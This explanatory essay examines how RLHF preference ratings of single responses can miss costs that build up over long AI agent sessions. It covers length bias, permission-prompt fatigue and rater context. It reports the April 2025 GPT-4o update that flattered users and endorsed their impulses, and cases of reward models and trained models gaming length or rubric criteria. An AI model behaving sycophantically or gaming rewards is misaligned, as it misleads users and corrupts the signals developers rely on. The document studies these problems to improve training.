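# Why Ratings of Single Responses Miss the Costs of Long AI Agent Sessions

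## How preference ratings are collected and what a long session asks of a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A model trained only on large amounts of existing text will often continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, and part of this post-training relies on people's judgements of which answers are better. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

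Many people now use these assistants as agents. The user states a goal, and the assistant works towards it over many steps by reading files, running programs and changing code or documents. The user has to read the agent's reports, wait for it, answer its questions, and check and correct the result. Each demand may be small, but a session can contain dozens, and a judgement about one answer covers only a small part of that work. Working out how much it misses, and what else developers could measure, involves psychology as well as machine learning, because the answers depend partly on how people remember long experiences.

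### From two responses to a trained assistant

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would rate an answer. Finally, the first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

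Suppose the prompt is "Why does my script crash when the file is empty?" Response A gives a two-line fix. Response B gives the same fix after four paragraphs on how programs read files. A rater, a person who judges responses for training or evaluation, sees both and marks a preference on a scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while an early one at Anthropic had eight points and no tie. The rater marks A as slightly better. Lambert explains that developers usually then discard the strength of the preference and record only which response won. This judgement of one response to one prompt is a single-response rating, whether or not the rater also saw an earlier conversation.

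The reward model is typically a language model altered so that it outputs one number, a score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

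Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Over many thousands of comparisons, this produces scores that fit the raters' choices as well as a single number per response can.

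The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no unit such as minutes, and whatever the two responses have in common does not affect the comparison. If A and B would each take five minutes to read, the rater's choice does not show whether five minutes was too long.

In the last step, developers normally penalize the assistant for straying far from the model they started with. The reward model only approximates what people want, so without this penalty the assistant can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly.

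Ratings are one of several influences on a current assistant. Lambert lists two other main methods of post-training, which are imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. This kind of reinforcement learning has grown a great deal with the arrival of coding agents. Language models also supply some of the preference judgements that people used to give, though the leading companies do not publish the proportions. According to Lambert, preference training mostly affects style and tastes that are hard to put into a rule. Ratings therefore probably have less effect on whether an agent's code passes its tests than on how long its reports are and how often it stops to ask something, both of which take up the user's time.

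### Each prompt as a separate decision

Most of this training uses a mathematical setting called the contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner sees a situation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. In RLHF, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response and the reward is the score. The next prompt comes from a prepared collection, regardless of what the assistant has just written. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), a theoretical paper, adopts the same setting and presents it as the recent norm.

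Conversations fit this scheme only awkwardly. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual conversion in *Regressing the Relative Future*. For a twelve-turn conversation, for example, the developer joins everything before the last reply into one long prompt and trains the assistant on that reply alone. The assistant sees the earlier conversation, but another model, or an older version of the same one, wrote the earlier replies, and the assistant never sees in training where its own replies would have led. Gao and colleagues connect this with known weaknesses in long conversations, such as a failure to ask for missing information.

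Raters normally give a preference only at the final prompt of a conversation, according to Lambert. In some projects, they choose an answer at every turn and the conversation continues from it, but each choice can still enter training as a separate comparison.

Rating one response at a time is practical because developers know which response each score refers to. If a score arrived only after twelve turns, they would have to work out which turn or behaviour caused it, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. Some methods do train on later turns, in some cases with a user simulator (a language model that plays the user), but Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that most preference methods still treated every task as a single turn.

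### Paid raters and users who click

Most raters are paid workers. Anthropic stated in its September 2026 documentation for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. A company that buys such data agrees on detailed written instructions with the supplier and receives the ratings in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks.

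A paid rater usually has no use for the answer. In the script example, the rater does not own the script and will not be running it tomorrow. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises this kind of data because it consists of static, isolated queries, whereas real users come back, revise the request and change their goals midway. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists it as an open question whether preferences expressed as paid work carry over to users at all. But a paid rater can follow a common standard and take time over both responses, which a user in the middle of a task may not want to do.

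Users also rate responses. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response. A thumb rating records only good or bad, with no second answer for comparison. It comes from someone with a real need, but it still covers only one response, and the user can click before finding out whether the advice worked. Hindsight feedback is a judgement given after the consequences are known or have been simulated.

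OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company concluded that this change and others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had also tested the update on a small group of users, looking at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. Patterns of use are a behavioural signal, which measures what people do rather than what they say when asked.

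### One coding session, turn by turn

A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does before the next one. An agentic session is a run of turns in which the assistant uses tools and changes files or other systems to work towards the user's goal. A user cost is the time, attention or effort that a response takes from the user.

In an invented but ordinary session, a developer maintains a web page that lists a shop's orders. The developer asks a coding agent to add a button that downloads the list as a spreadsheet, and mentions that the project does not allow new software libraries.

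The agent spends a few minutes going through the project's files and then presents a forty-line plan. Waiting for the plan and reading it are the first two burdens on the user. In recorded sessions from real users, *SWE-chat* (2026) found that the agent's running time closely tracked total session length, so the agent was working for most of the session while the user was free to watch or leave. Waiting is less of a burden for someone who has other work to do than for someone who has to keep checking the screen.

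In the second turn the developer accepts the plan, and the agent starts asking for permission to edit a file, run a command, then edit another file. Each request takes time and attention, and users tend to review requests less carefully as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, calls these requests safe but tedious and warns that "after the tenth approval you're not really reviewing anymore". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do read when there is something to decide. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a staged coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5%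 after fifty or more requests.

Users are being asked for fewer approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in a mode where an automated check handles most approvals, so a user on one of these plans might go through the second turn without any approval requests.

Next the agent stops to ask whether the file should include cancelled orders. The developer has to recall how the shop's accountant uses the list before answering in the third turn. Answering takes attention, but a good question can prevent a lot of rework, and Anthropic recommends having Claude interview the user before any large piece of work. Its guide also mentions unnecessary questions, where the agent asks about something already covered in the project's instruction file.

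The agent then reports that the button is finished, and the developer has to check by opening the page, downloading a file, comparing it with the list and reading the changed code. If the agent has no test it can run, the user becomes "the verification loop", in Anthropic's phrase, and every mistake waits until the user notices it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) cites a finding by Mozannar and colleagues that even with older tools, which only suggested the next lines of code, developers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions. With agents, the same paper put average user effort at more than 12 minutes, which covers both understanding what the agent had done and writing the next prompt. The researchers could not time the two separately but suspected that understanding took longer.

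In the fourth turn, the developer points out that the dates are in the wrong format. This is correcting, one form of pushback, which is any user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the assistant's work. The agent installs a new library to fix the dates, so in the fifth turn the developer has to repeat that the project does not allow new libraries. Repeating an instruction is perhaps the most irritating demand on the list, since the user has already done that work once. According to Anthropic, this happens in long sessions because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and as files and messages fill that space, the model becomes less likely to follow earlier instructions. After two failed corrections on the same point, Anthropic advises clearing the conversation and starting again with a better prompt, which the user also has to write.

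Users often repeat requests in ordinary chat too. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages retried an earlier request with some feedback added, and another 5% repeated the request without adding anything.

The agent removes the library, the dates stay correct, and the session ends with a working button.

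The time each part takes varies with the person and the task. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) timed the activities in programming tasks that took 61 minutes on average. Reviewing the assistant's responses took 11.7 minutes, more than any other activity, and preparing and writing roughly eight prompts took 7.5 minutes. All the participants used screen readers, software that speaks the screen's contents aloud, so these figures are only a rough guide to other programmers' times. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 engineers described how they had lost time with coding agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, trouble with the surrounding tools in 24%, prompting and steering in 21%, and verifying in 18%.

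A session can demand a lot of a user and still be well worth having. In the same case study, 51% of technical users of agents said that agents lowered their mental load, while 31% said that agents raised it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and both times 69% felt that they spent less time overall on six common development tasks. Reviewing was the only one of the six for which the average answer did not lean towards less time.

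### Four terms from the psychology of experience

Asking the developer afterwards how the session went seems the obvious way to capture all this. Psychologists have long studied how such judgements relate to the experience, and four of their terms come up often in the debate.

Total utility is the sum, over time, of how good or bad each moment was when the person lived it. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the whole experience to have been. Studies have found that these later judgements depend little on how long the experience lasted (duration neglect) and follow the most intense moment and the last moment more closely than the other moments (the peak-end rule).

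A made-up example shows how much the two kinds of utility can differ. Suppose the developer scores every minute from −10 to +10. Forty minutes of reading, waiting and checking get −1 each, the minute when the forbidden library turns up gets −6, and the last minute, with the button working, gets +5. Total utility is −41. If a better agent cut the forty minutes to ten, the total would be −11. A strict version of the peak-end rule, which predicts the later judgement from the average of the peak and the end, gives −0.5 for both sessions. If the developer's memory worked this way, a rating of the whole session would not reflect the thirty minutes saved.

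## The case that single-response ratings miss accumulated costs

Critics argue that rating single responses teaches assistants habits that help a rater once but waste a user's time over a long session. To support this, they need to specify what differs between the one turn a rater judges and the whole session a user goes through. It isn't enough to point out that six seconds of reading, repeated 40 times, takes four minutes, because the benefits of that reading add up as well.

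### When repetition changes nothing

Suppose an assistant ends every reply with a closing paragraph. In turn t, the paragraph gives the user a benefit b(t) and a cost c(t), both in seconds. Its value over a session of n turns is

V = [b(1) − c(1)] + [b(2) − c(2)] + … + [b(n) − c(n)]

A rater who weighs benefit and cost correctly prefers the reply with the paragraph whenever the benefit in that turn exceeds the cost. If both are the same in every turn, the total over n turns is V = n(b − c), which has the same sign as b − c, so repetition makes the difference larger without changing which reply is better. For example, a paragraph that saves five seconds but takes six to read loses one second per turn and 40 seconds over 40 turns, and a careful rater would reject it the first time.

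### Five conditions that create a bias

The most obvious condition is that the rater does not bear the cost. Suppose the rater gives the user's cost, c, only a fraction w of its true weight. The rater then accepts any behaviour whose benefit exceeds w × c, even if the benefit is smaller than c. With w = 0.5, the closing paragraph saves five seconds and takes six, but the rater counts only three of the six, so the rater approves of it and the user loses a second every turn. w probably depends on the kind of cost, since paid raters have to read the response but are not affected by a bug that surfaces a day later.

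Even the time it takes to read an answer may have little effect on which of two answers someone picks. People normally read both before choosing, so picking the shorter one saves them no time. The same applies to users who compare two answers in their own chats.

Single-response ratings are also biased when a behavior becomes less useful with repetition but stays just as burdensome. A warning that a command will delete files is useful the first time, but by the tenth the user already knows. A permission request still interrupts the user even when they approve it out of habit.

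Some costs of a response appear in later turns, so a person rating that response alone will not see them. One reason is that a model normally reads the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, before each new reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming chat. The user asked for code using one data analysis method in turn 2 and a different method in turn 5. The model copied a setting from its earlier answer into the new code, which caused a bug. The model wrote correct code when the earlier answer was removed from its input.

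The same researchers tested how much the earlier replies matter in general. They had four models, the newest being GPT-5.2, answer later turns of real conversations with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers that were as good or better, and the median answer was about 25% shorter. When the models were given the full replies, they tended to repeat what they had already written. A long reply can therefore make later replies longer too, which gives the user more to read.

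*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studied a related problem in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Performance fell by 39% on average when the simulated user revealed a task's requirements one at a time instead of all at once. When the models received the same pieces of information in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the loss came mainly from the back-and-forth. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted, and the model could later treat these assumptions as the user's requirements. The set-up was harsher than most real conversations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a rater who sees only the first reply may well prefer a complete, confident answer to a short one that leaves unspecified details open.

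Benefits can also appear in later turns. For example, a rater who sees only the agent's question about cancelled orders may undervalue it because the rework it prevents would have come later. Single-response ratings can therefore be too high or too low, which is the main argument for hindsight feedback.

Costs can also compound. Forty interruptions are then more than 40 times as disruptive as one, because the user is more tired or less attentive each time. In hospitals, staff who receive many computer alerts begin to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible mechanisms: overload, from the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

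*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some hospitals they switched alarms off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically reported dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

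A coding agent's permission requests differ from hospital alarms in many ways, but in Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, refusals were also rarer late in a session. A rater who judges a single request with a fresh mind can't notice this drop.

Finally, the rater may not see what the user has already read or written. The user may have read the same explanation three turns earlier, or may have written the project's rules in a file that the rater never opens. Without that history, a repeated explanation looks helpful. Showing raters the earlier conversation solves part of the problem, but a long agentic session can contain more text than a rater is likely to read.

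### An illustrative example: a recap in every reply

In an example with invented numbers, an agent begins each reply with a recap of what it has done and what remains, which takes six seconds to read. The first recap saves the user 20 seconds of looking through the agent's work. After that, the user mostly knows where things stand, so each further recap saves only two seconds.

| After turn | Seconds saved so far | Seconds spent reading | Net result |
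|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| 4 | 26 | 24 | +2 |
| 5 | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| 20 | 58 | 120 | −62 |
| 40 | 98 | 240 | −142 |

A rater who judges the first turn finds a gain of 14 seconds and correctly prefers the reply with the recap. Each later recap loses the user four seconds, so by the fifth turn the user is worse off than with no recaps, and after 40 turns has lost a net 142 seconds.

The result depends heavily on where the developer collects the ratings. A rater who judges turn 20, sees the earlier conversation and pictures the user's situation would find that the recap loses the user four seconds, and would reject it. Enough such ratings could teach the assistant to recap once and then stop, which is the best policy in the example. The bias appears if most of the rated prompts are opening messages, or if raters see turn 20 without its history and credit the recap with the full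 20 seconds.

The result also depends on each recap taking the same amount of time, but users learn to skip text they don't need. If the first recap takes six seconds and each later one takes only one second to skip, the session ends with a gain of 53 seconds. The user loses time overall only if the later recaps take more than about 2.4 seconds each. Arithmetic alone therefore can't show whether a repeated habit harms users, because that depends on how they actually read.

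### Small costs are hard to detect

Even if raters weigh everything correctly, a small cost may leave too faint a trace in their choices. Suppose a cost lowers a response's score by 0.02 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the two responses are otherwise equally good. The probability that the rater picks the response without the cost is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.02)) ≈ 50.5%

The cost moves the rater's choice by half a percentage point. To find out how many comparisons it takes to detect such a shift, statisticians usually fix two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that a test will report an effect in one case out of 20 where there is none. A power of 80% means that the test will find a real effect of this size four times out of five. The number of comparisons is then roughly

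n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 78,000

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates, 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even choice, and 0.005 is the shift. Because the shift is squared, detecting a cost half as large takes four times as many comparisons, about 314,000. Detecting a cost of 0.1 takes only about 3,100. The cost of 0.02 is an assumption, and raters may find some habits much more annoying than that.

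For comparison, WebGPT, a dataset of human ratings of long answers to open questions, has 19,600 comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a filtered training set of 70,781 comparisons from Anthropic's public ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, has released 135,634 votes on 53 models from about three months, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). A pair helps to detect the habit only if one response has it and the other doesn't, and such pairs may be a small share of any dataset. Companies also hold private ratings, which may be far more numerous.

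Training a reward model picks up whatever tendency the sample has, even one that isn't statistically significant, and in a small sample that tendency can easily point the wrong way. If all 19,600 WebGPT pairs differed only in our 0.02 habit, there would be about an 8% chance that the worse responses won more often. If only a tenth of the pairs differed this way, the chance would be about a third. This error is noise rather than bias, since it is equally likely to exaggerate the habit's harm, but for a developer who trains one assistant on one dataset, the practical effect can be similar.

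Comparing whole sessions looks much more efficient in theory. If 40 costs of 0.02 added up to a difference of 0.8, about 69% of judges would prefer the better session, and roughly 50 comparisons would be enough to detect it. This assumes that judges actually add up all 40 costs. If a developer already suspects a particular habit, it is simpler to time how long users spend on it.

### The taste for longer answers

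Ratings have made models' answers longer, which takes up more of users' time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three datasets and examined how much of the improvement in reward came from length. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so almost all of it had come from writing more. The share that remained was 27% for synthetic preferences over dialogues and 53% for technical questions.

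They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward for reaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of humans, and they may also favor longer responses.

Raters' weak preference for longer answers had a much stronger effect on the models trained on their ratings. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. The reward model trained on their choices gave scores that had a 0.72 correlation with length among answers to the same question, and the assistant trained on those scores more than doubled the length of its answers. Reward models learn to use length easily, and Singhal and colleagues found that the models' most confident predictions, including wrong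 ones, tended to favor the longer answer.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar exaggeration in newer models. They made answers wordier without adding substance, and the models they tested picked the padded version 60.1% of the time. They also rewrote answers to add list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, a reward model's choices correlated with the feature at +0.36, while people's choices correlated at −0.12. This suggests that raters are only partly to blame for padding.

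By 2026, some reward models favoured long answers and others favoured short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models mathematics problems with a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect one. All five scored the short and wordy correct answers differently. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised wordy answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Such corrections can also create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty on length made a model overconfident.

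Recent estimates of how strongly length affects preferences vary a good deal. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model's preferred answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the human preference for longer answers as consistent but modest. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than rejected ones, even when they were no safer.

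Sources other than human raters can also make responses longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against lists of criteria went from 2,086 to 5,778 characters per response. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but the paper does not establish that this caused the growth.

People also tended to prefer long answers in their own conversations, which suggests that paid raters' preference for length doesn't come merely from having no use for the time saved. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app where users chat freely and occasionally compare two answers mid-conversation. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users even tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests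 that they may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, but says some unmeasured factor could also explain it.

However, these users saved no time by choosing the shorter or faster answer. The app displayed both answers side by side as the models wrote them, so a user comparing them had to wait for and read both. Most requests were also conversational, and only 12.4% were for coding, so the result may not carry over to people supervising an agent.

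Many people may simply want more detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Of twelve text features, length was most strongly associated with the ratings, with each standard deviation of extra length corresponding to 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. But the median response was only 57 words long, and in their written comments 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. Both percentages are probably too low, because the method for finding these requests missed many of them.

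In the same analysis, participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, so ratings of single responses can reflect a dislike of long text. The association between length and ratings also fell from 5.56 to 1.84 points after the first turn. That would fit a benefit that fades as the conversation goes on, but the later comparisons were between two responses from the same model, so the figures are not directly comparable.

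Research on length shows that a slight preference in ratings can produce a large change in behaviour. None of these studies added up the burden of the extra text on a user over a whole session, so they don't establish whether the longer answers were a net loss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The other well-known case is the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI also explains why it released the update despite some warnings.

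The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking with each new model before its release, reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It launched the new version despite the testers' concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

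The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, but three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

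They also differ somewhat on the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its published account, the company was more cautious and blamed several changes, including those to the model's memory of past chats. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

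This is good evidence that approval in the moment can mislead developers, both when they train a model and when they decide whether to release it. It is much weaker evidence about costs that are small in each reply and add up over a long session, because users complained about the flattery right away and a single reply often showed the problem. For example, when one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

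The A/B test also went beyond single responses by measuring how often people returned over a period of days, and the flattering version did better on that measure too. Measuring for longer would not have helped if OpenAI had kept counting visits as a sign of success.

The aftermath suggests that a milder fault can last longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the late-March version, which had been the default for about a month before the April update. OpenAI had just restored that version because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

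## The case for keeping single-response ratings and repairing them

Many of these faults come from how developers collect ratings. A developer can show raters more of the conversation, recruit different raters or correct for length while still asking which of two responses is better. This comparison has advantages that are hard to replace.

A rater's answer refers to a particular response, so the developer doesn't have to work out which part of a session led to it. The comparison is also fair, because both responses follow the same conversation and a difficult task or an impatient user affects them equally. Two whole sessions, however, start to differ after the first reply, because the user's next message depends on it.

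Single-response ratings also take little effort to collect. Lambert notes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves. Judging two short answers takes minutes, while following a complete agentic session might take a rater an hour.

### Adding up moments

Defenders can also draw on a theory of how to value experiences that last. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, set out conditions under which the total utility of an experience is the sum of its moments. They start from reports of how good or bad each moment feels, on a scale where zero is neutral. Adding a neutral stretch must not change the value of the experience, and improving any moment must not make the whole worse. The crucial condition is separability: if one stretch is better than another, swapping it in improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.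 Apart from some technical assumptions, anyone who accepts these conditions has to rank experiences by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the utility reported at time t, and v converts the reports to a common scale, with v(0) = 0. If the reports are already evenly spaced, so that a step from 2 to 3 means as much as a step from 6 to 7, v is unnecessary and the total is the sum of the reports over time. The theory is also time-neutral, so a bad minute counts the same at the start of a session as at the end.

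A practical advantage of a sum is that a random sample of its parts is enough to estimate it, so nobody has to remember the whole session. If a user rates five randomly chosen turns out of 40, eight times the sum of those ratings is an unbiased estimate of the total.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that separability applies to moments rather than events. In their example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or working at a computer. The walk feels worse after tennis, but the report of that moment already includes the effect. Similarly, a user's annoyance at the tenth permission request would include the effect of the previous nine, so the sum of such reports can account for problems that compound.

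Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds this answer unconvincing. In one example, John plays football and then has a beer, which are worth 6 and 7 to him. If he has the beer first, it is worth 5, and football on a full stomach is worth −3. The total falls from 13 to 2 when the order is reversed. Mitrouchev concludes that separability is plausible only for episodes far enough apart not to affect each other. Kahneman and colleagues could reply that the example contains four different moments, not two moments reordered. But this reply is little help to a developer, who chooses responses, which are events like the football and the beer. The rating a recap earns in turn 1 is a poor guide to the value of the same recap in turn 20.

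Mitrouchev also questions time neutrality, since people may have reasons to care more about some times than others. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman had moved away from the whole programme and come to believe that people care more about being satisfied with the story of their lives than about how each moment feels. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) adds the practical concern that experiences meeting the 1997 criteria may be hard to identify.

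### Lived moments and raters' guesses

Even if the theory is right, applying it requires reports from the person having the experience, and a paid rater can only guess. Some guesses are good, as in a colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the average of the observer's highest and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. But the observer could watch the patients in person, while a rater sees only text and often has to imagine reading the fortieth message of its kind. People are bad at predicting even their own reactions to repetition. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition.

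Raters' guesses about users also differ from one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Preference scores also lack the zero point that the theory requires. Suppose a reward model scores every reply in a 20-turn session at 1.0 and every reply in a 30-turn session at 0.8. The sums are 20 and 24, so the longer session looks better. Subtracting 1 from every score changes none of the predicted preferences, but the sums become 0 and −6, so the shorter session looks better. A developer can learn from pairwise ratings which reply to prefer at a given turn, but not whether ten extra turns were worth having. Ratings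 on a scale with a neutral middle would help if people used the scale consistently.

Kahneman and colleagues also limit their theory to cases where someone has already decided that the quality of the experience is what matters. In a coding session, much of the value lies in the finished program. A sum of moments therefore measures the burden on the user better than the benefits.

### Showing raters the earlier conversation

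Letting raters read the earlier conversation removes the bias that comes from not knowing what the user has already seen, and reduces the bias in favour of habits that lose their value with repetition. In an early interface that Lambert shows, Anthropic already asked raters to review the full conversation before rating. *Amulet* (2025) tests AI judges on datasets with a similar format, which show the whole conversation but give alternatives only for the last response.

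The developer also needs ratings from many turns. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had participants choose between a model's reply and a human's at each of 23 turns. The model's share of the votes was 5% at turn 12 and 68% at turn 19, so a developer who sampled only one of those turns would have been badly misled. *TurnWise* (2026) isolates the effect of the conversation by comparing a model's reply late in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the reply from the conversation wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse.

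Raters still disagree when they have more context. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn independently, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Collecting many ratings from the same conversation helps less than it seems to, because consecutive turns are not independent, as *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out. If the correlation between neighbouring turns' scores is 0.5 and fades steadily with distance, 40 turns give about as much information about the average as 13 independent ones.

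### Correcting for length and style

Statistical control addresses raters' taste for long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the voting site LMArena, which is now called Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature, the probability that a voter prefers A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + g × (length of A − length of B))))

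The votes determine both the scores and g, the effect of length. The actual version also included the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. According to LMArena, these controls changed the ranking of models. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time in its own ranking.

Suppose a model's answers are 300 tokens longer than a rival's and win 60% of votes. If each extra 100 tokens adds 0.1 to the difference in scores, length accounts for 0.3 of the difference of about 0.4. If the answers were equally long, the model would win about 53% of votes.

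The correction removes the credit the model got for length, but it does not lower the score for the user's reading time. If 300 extra tokens take a minute to read, the corrected score ignores that minute. To decide how much to deduct for it, the developer needs information from outside the votes. The correction also treats all extra text alike, although some of it may be exactly what the user asked for.

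### Scoring brevity and progress

A rubric, a written list of criteria, can make raters consider costs they would otherwise overlook. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) includes one for voice agents, which handle tasks such as rebooking a flight by phone. A language model judges whether the agent keeps the conversation moving without repeating itself or forgetting what the caller said, and whether its replies are short enough to follow by ear. Timestamps show whether the agent interrupts or leaves long silences. To pass on the caller's experience, a conversation must score at least 0.5 for progress, 0.5 for conciseness and 0.8 for timing, because an average could hide a serious failure on one measure.

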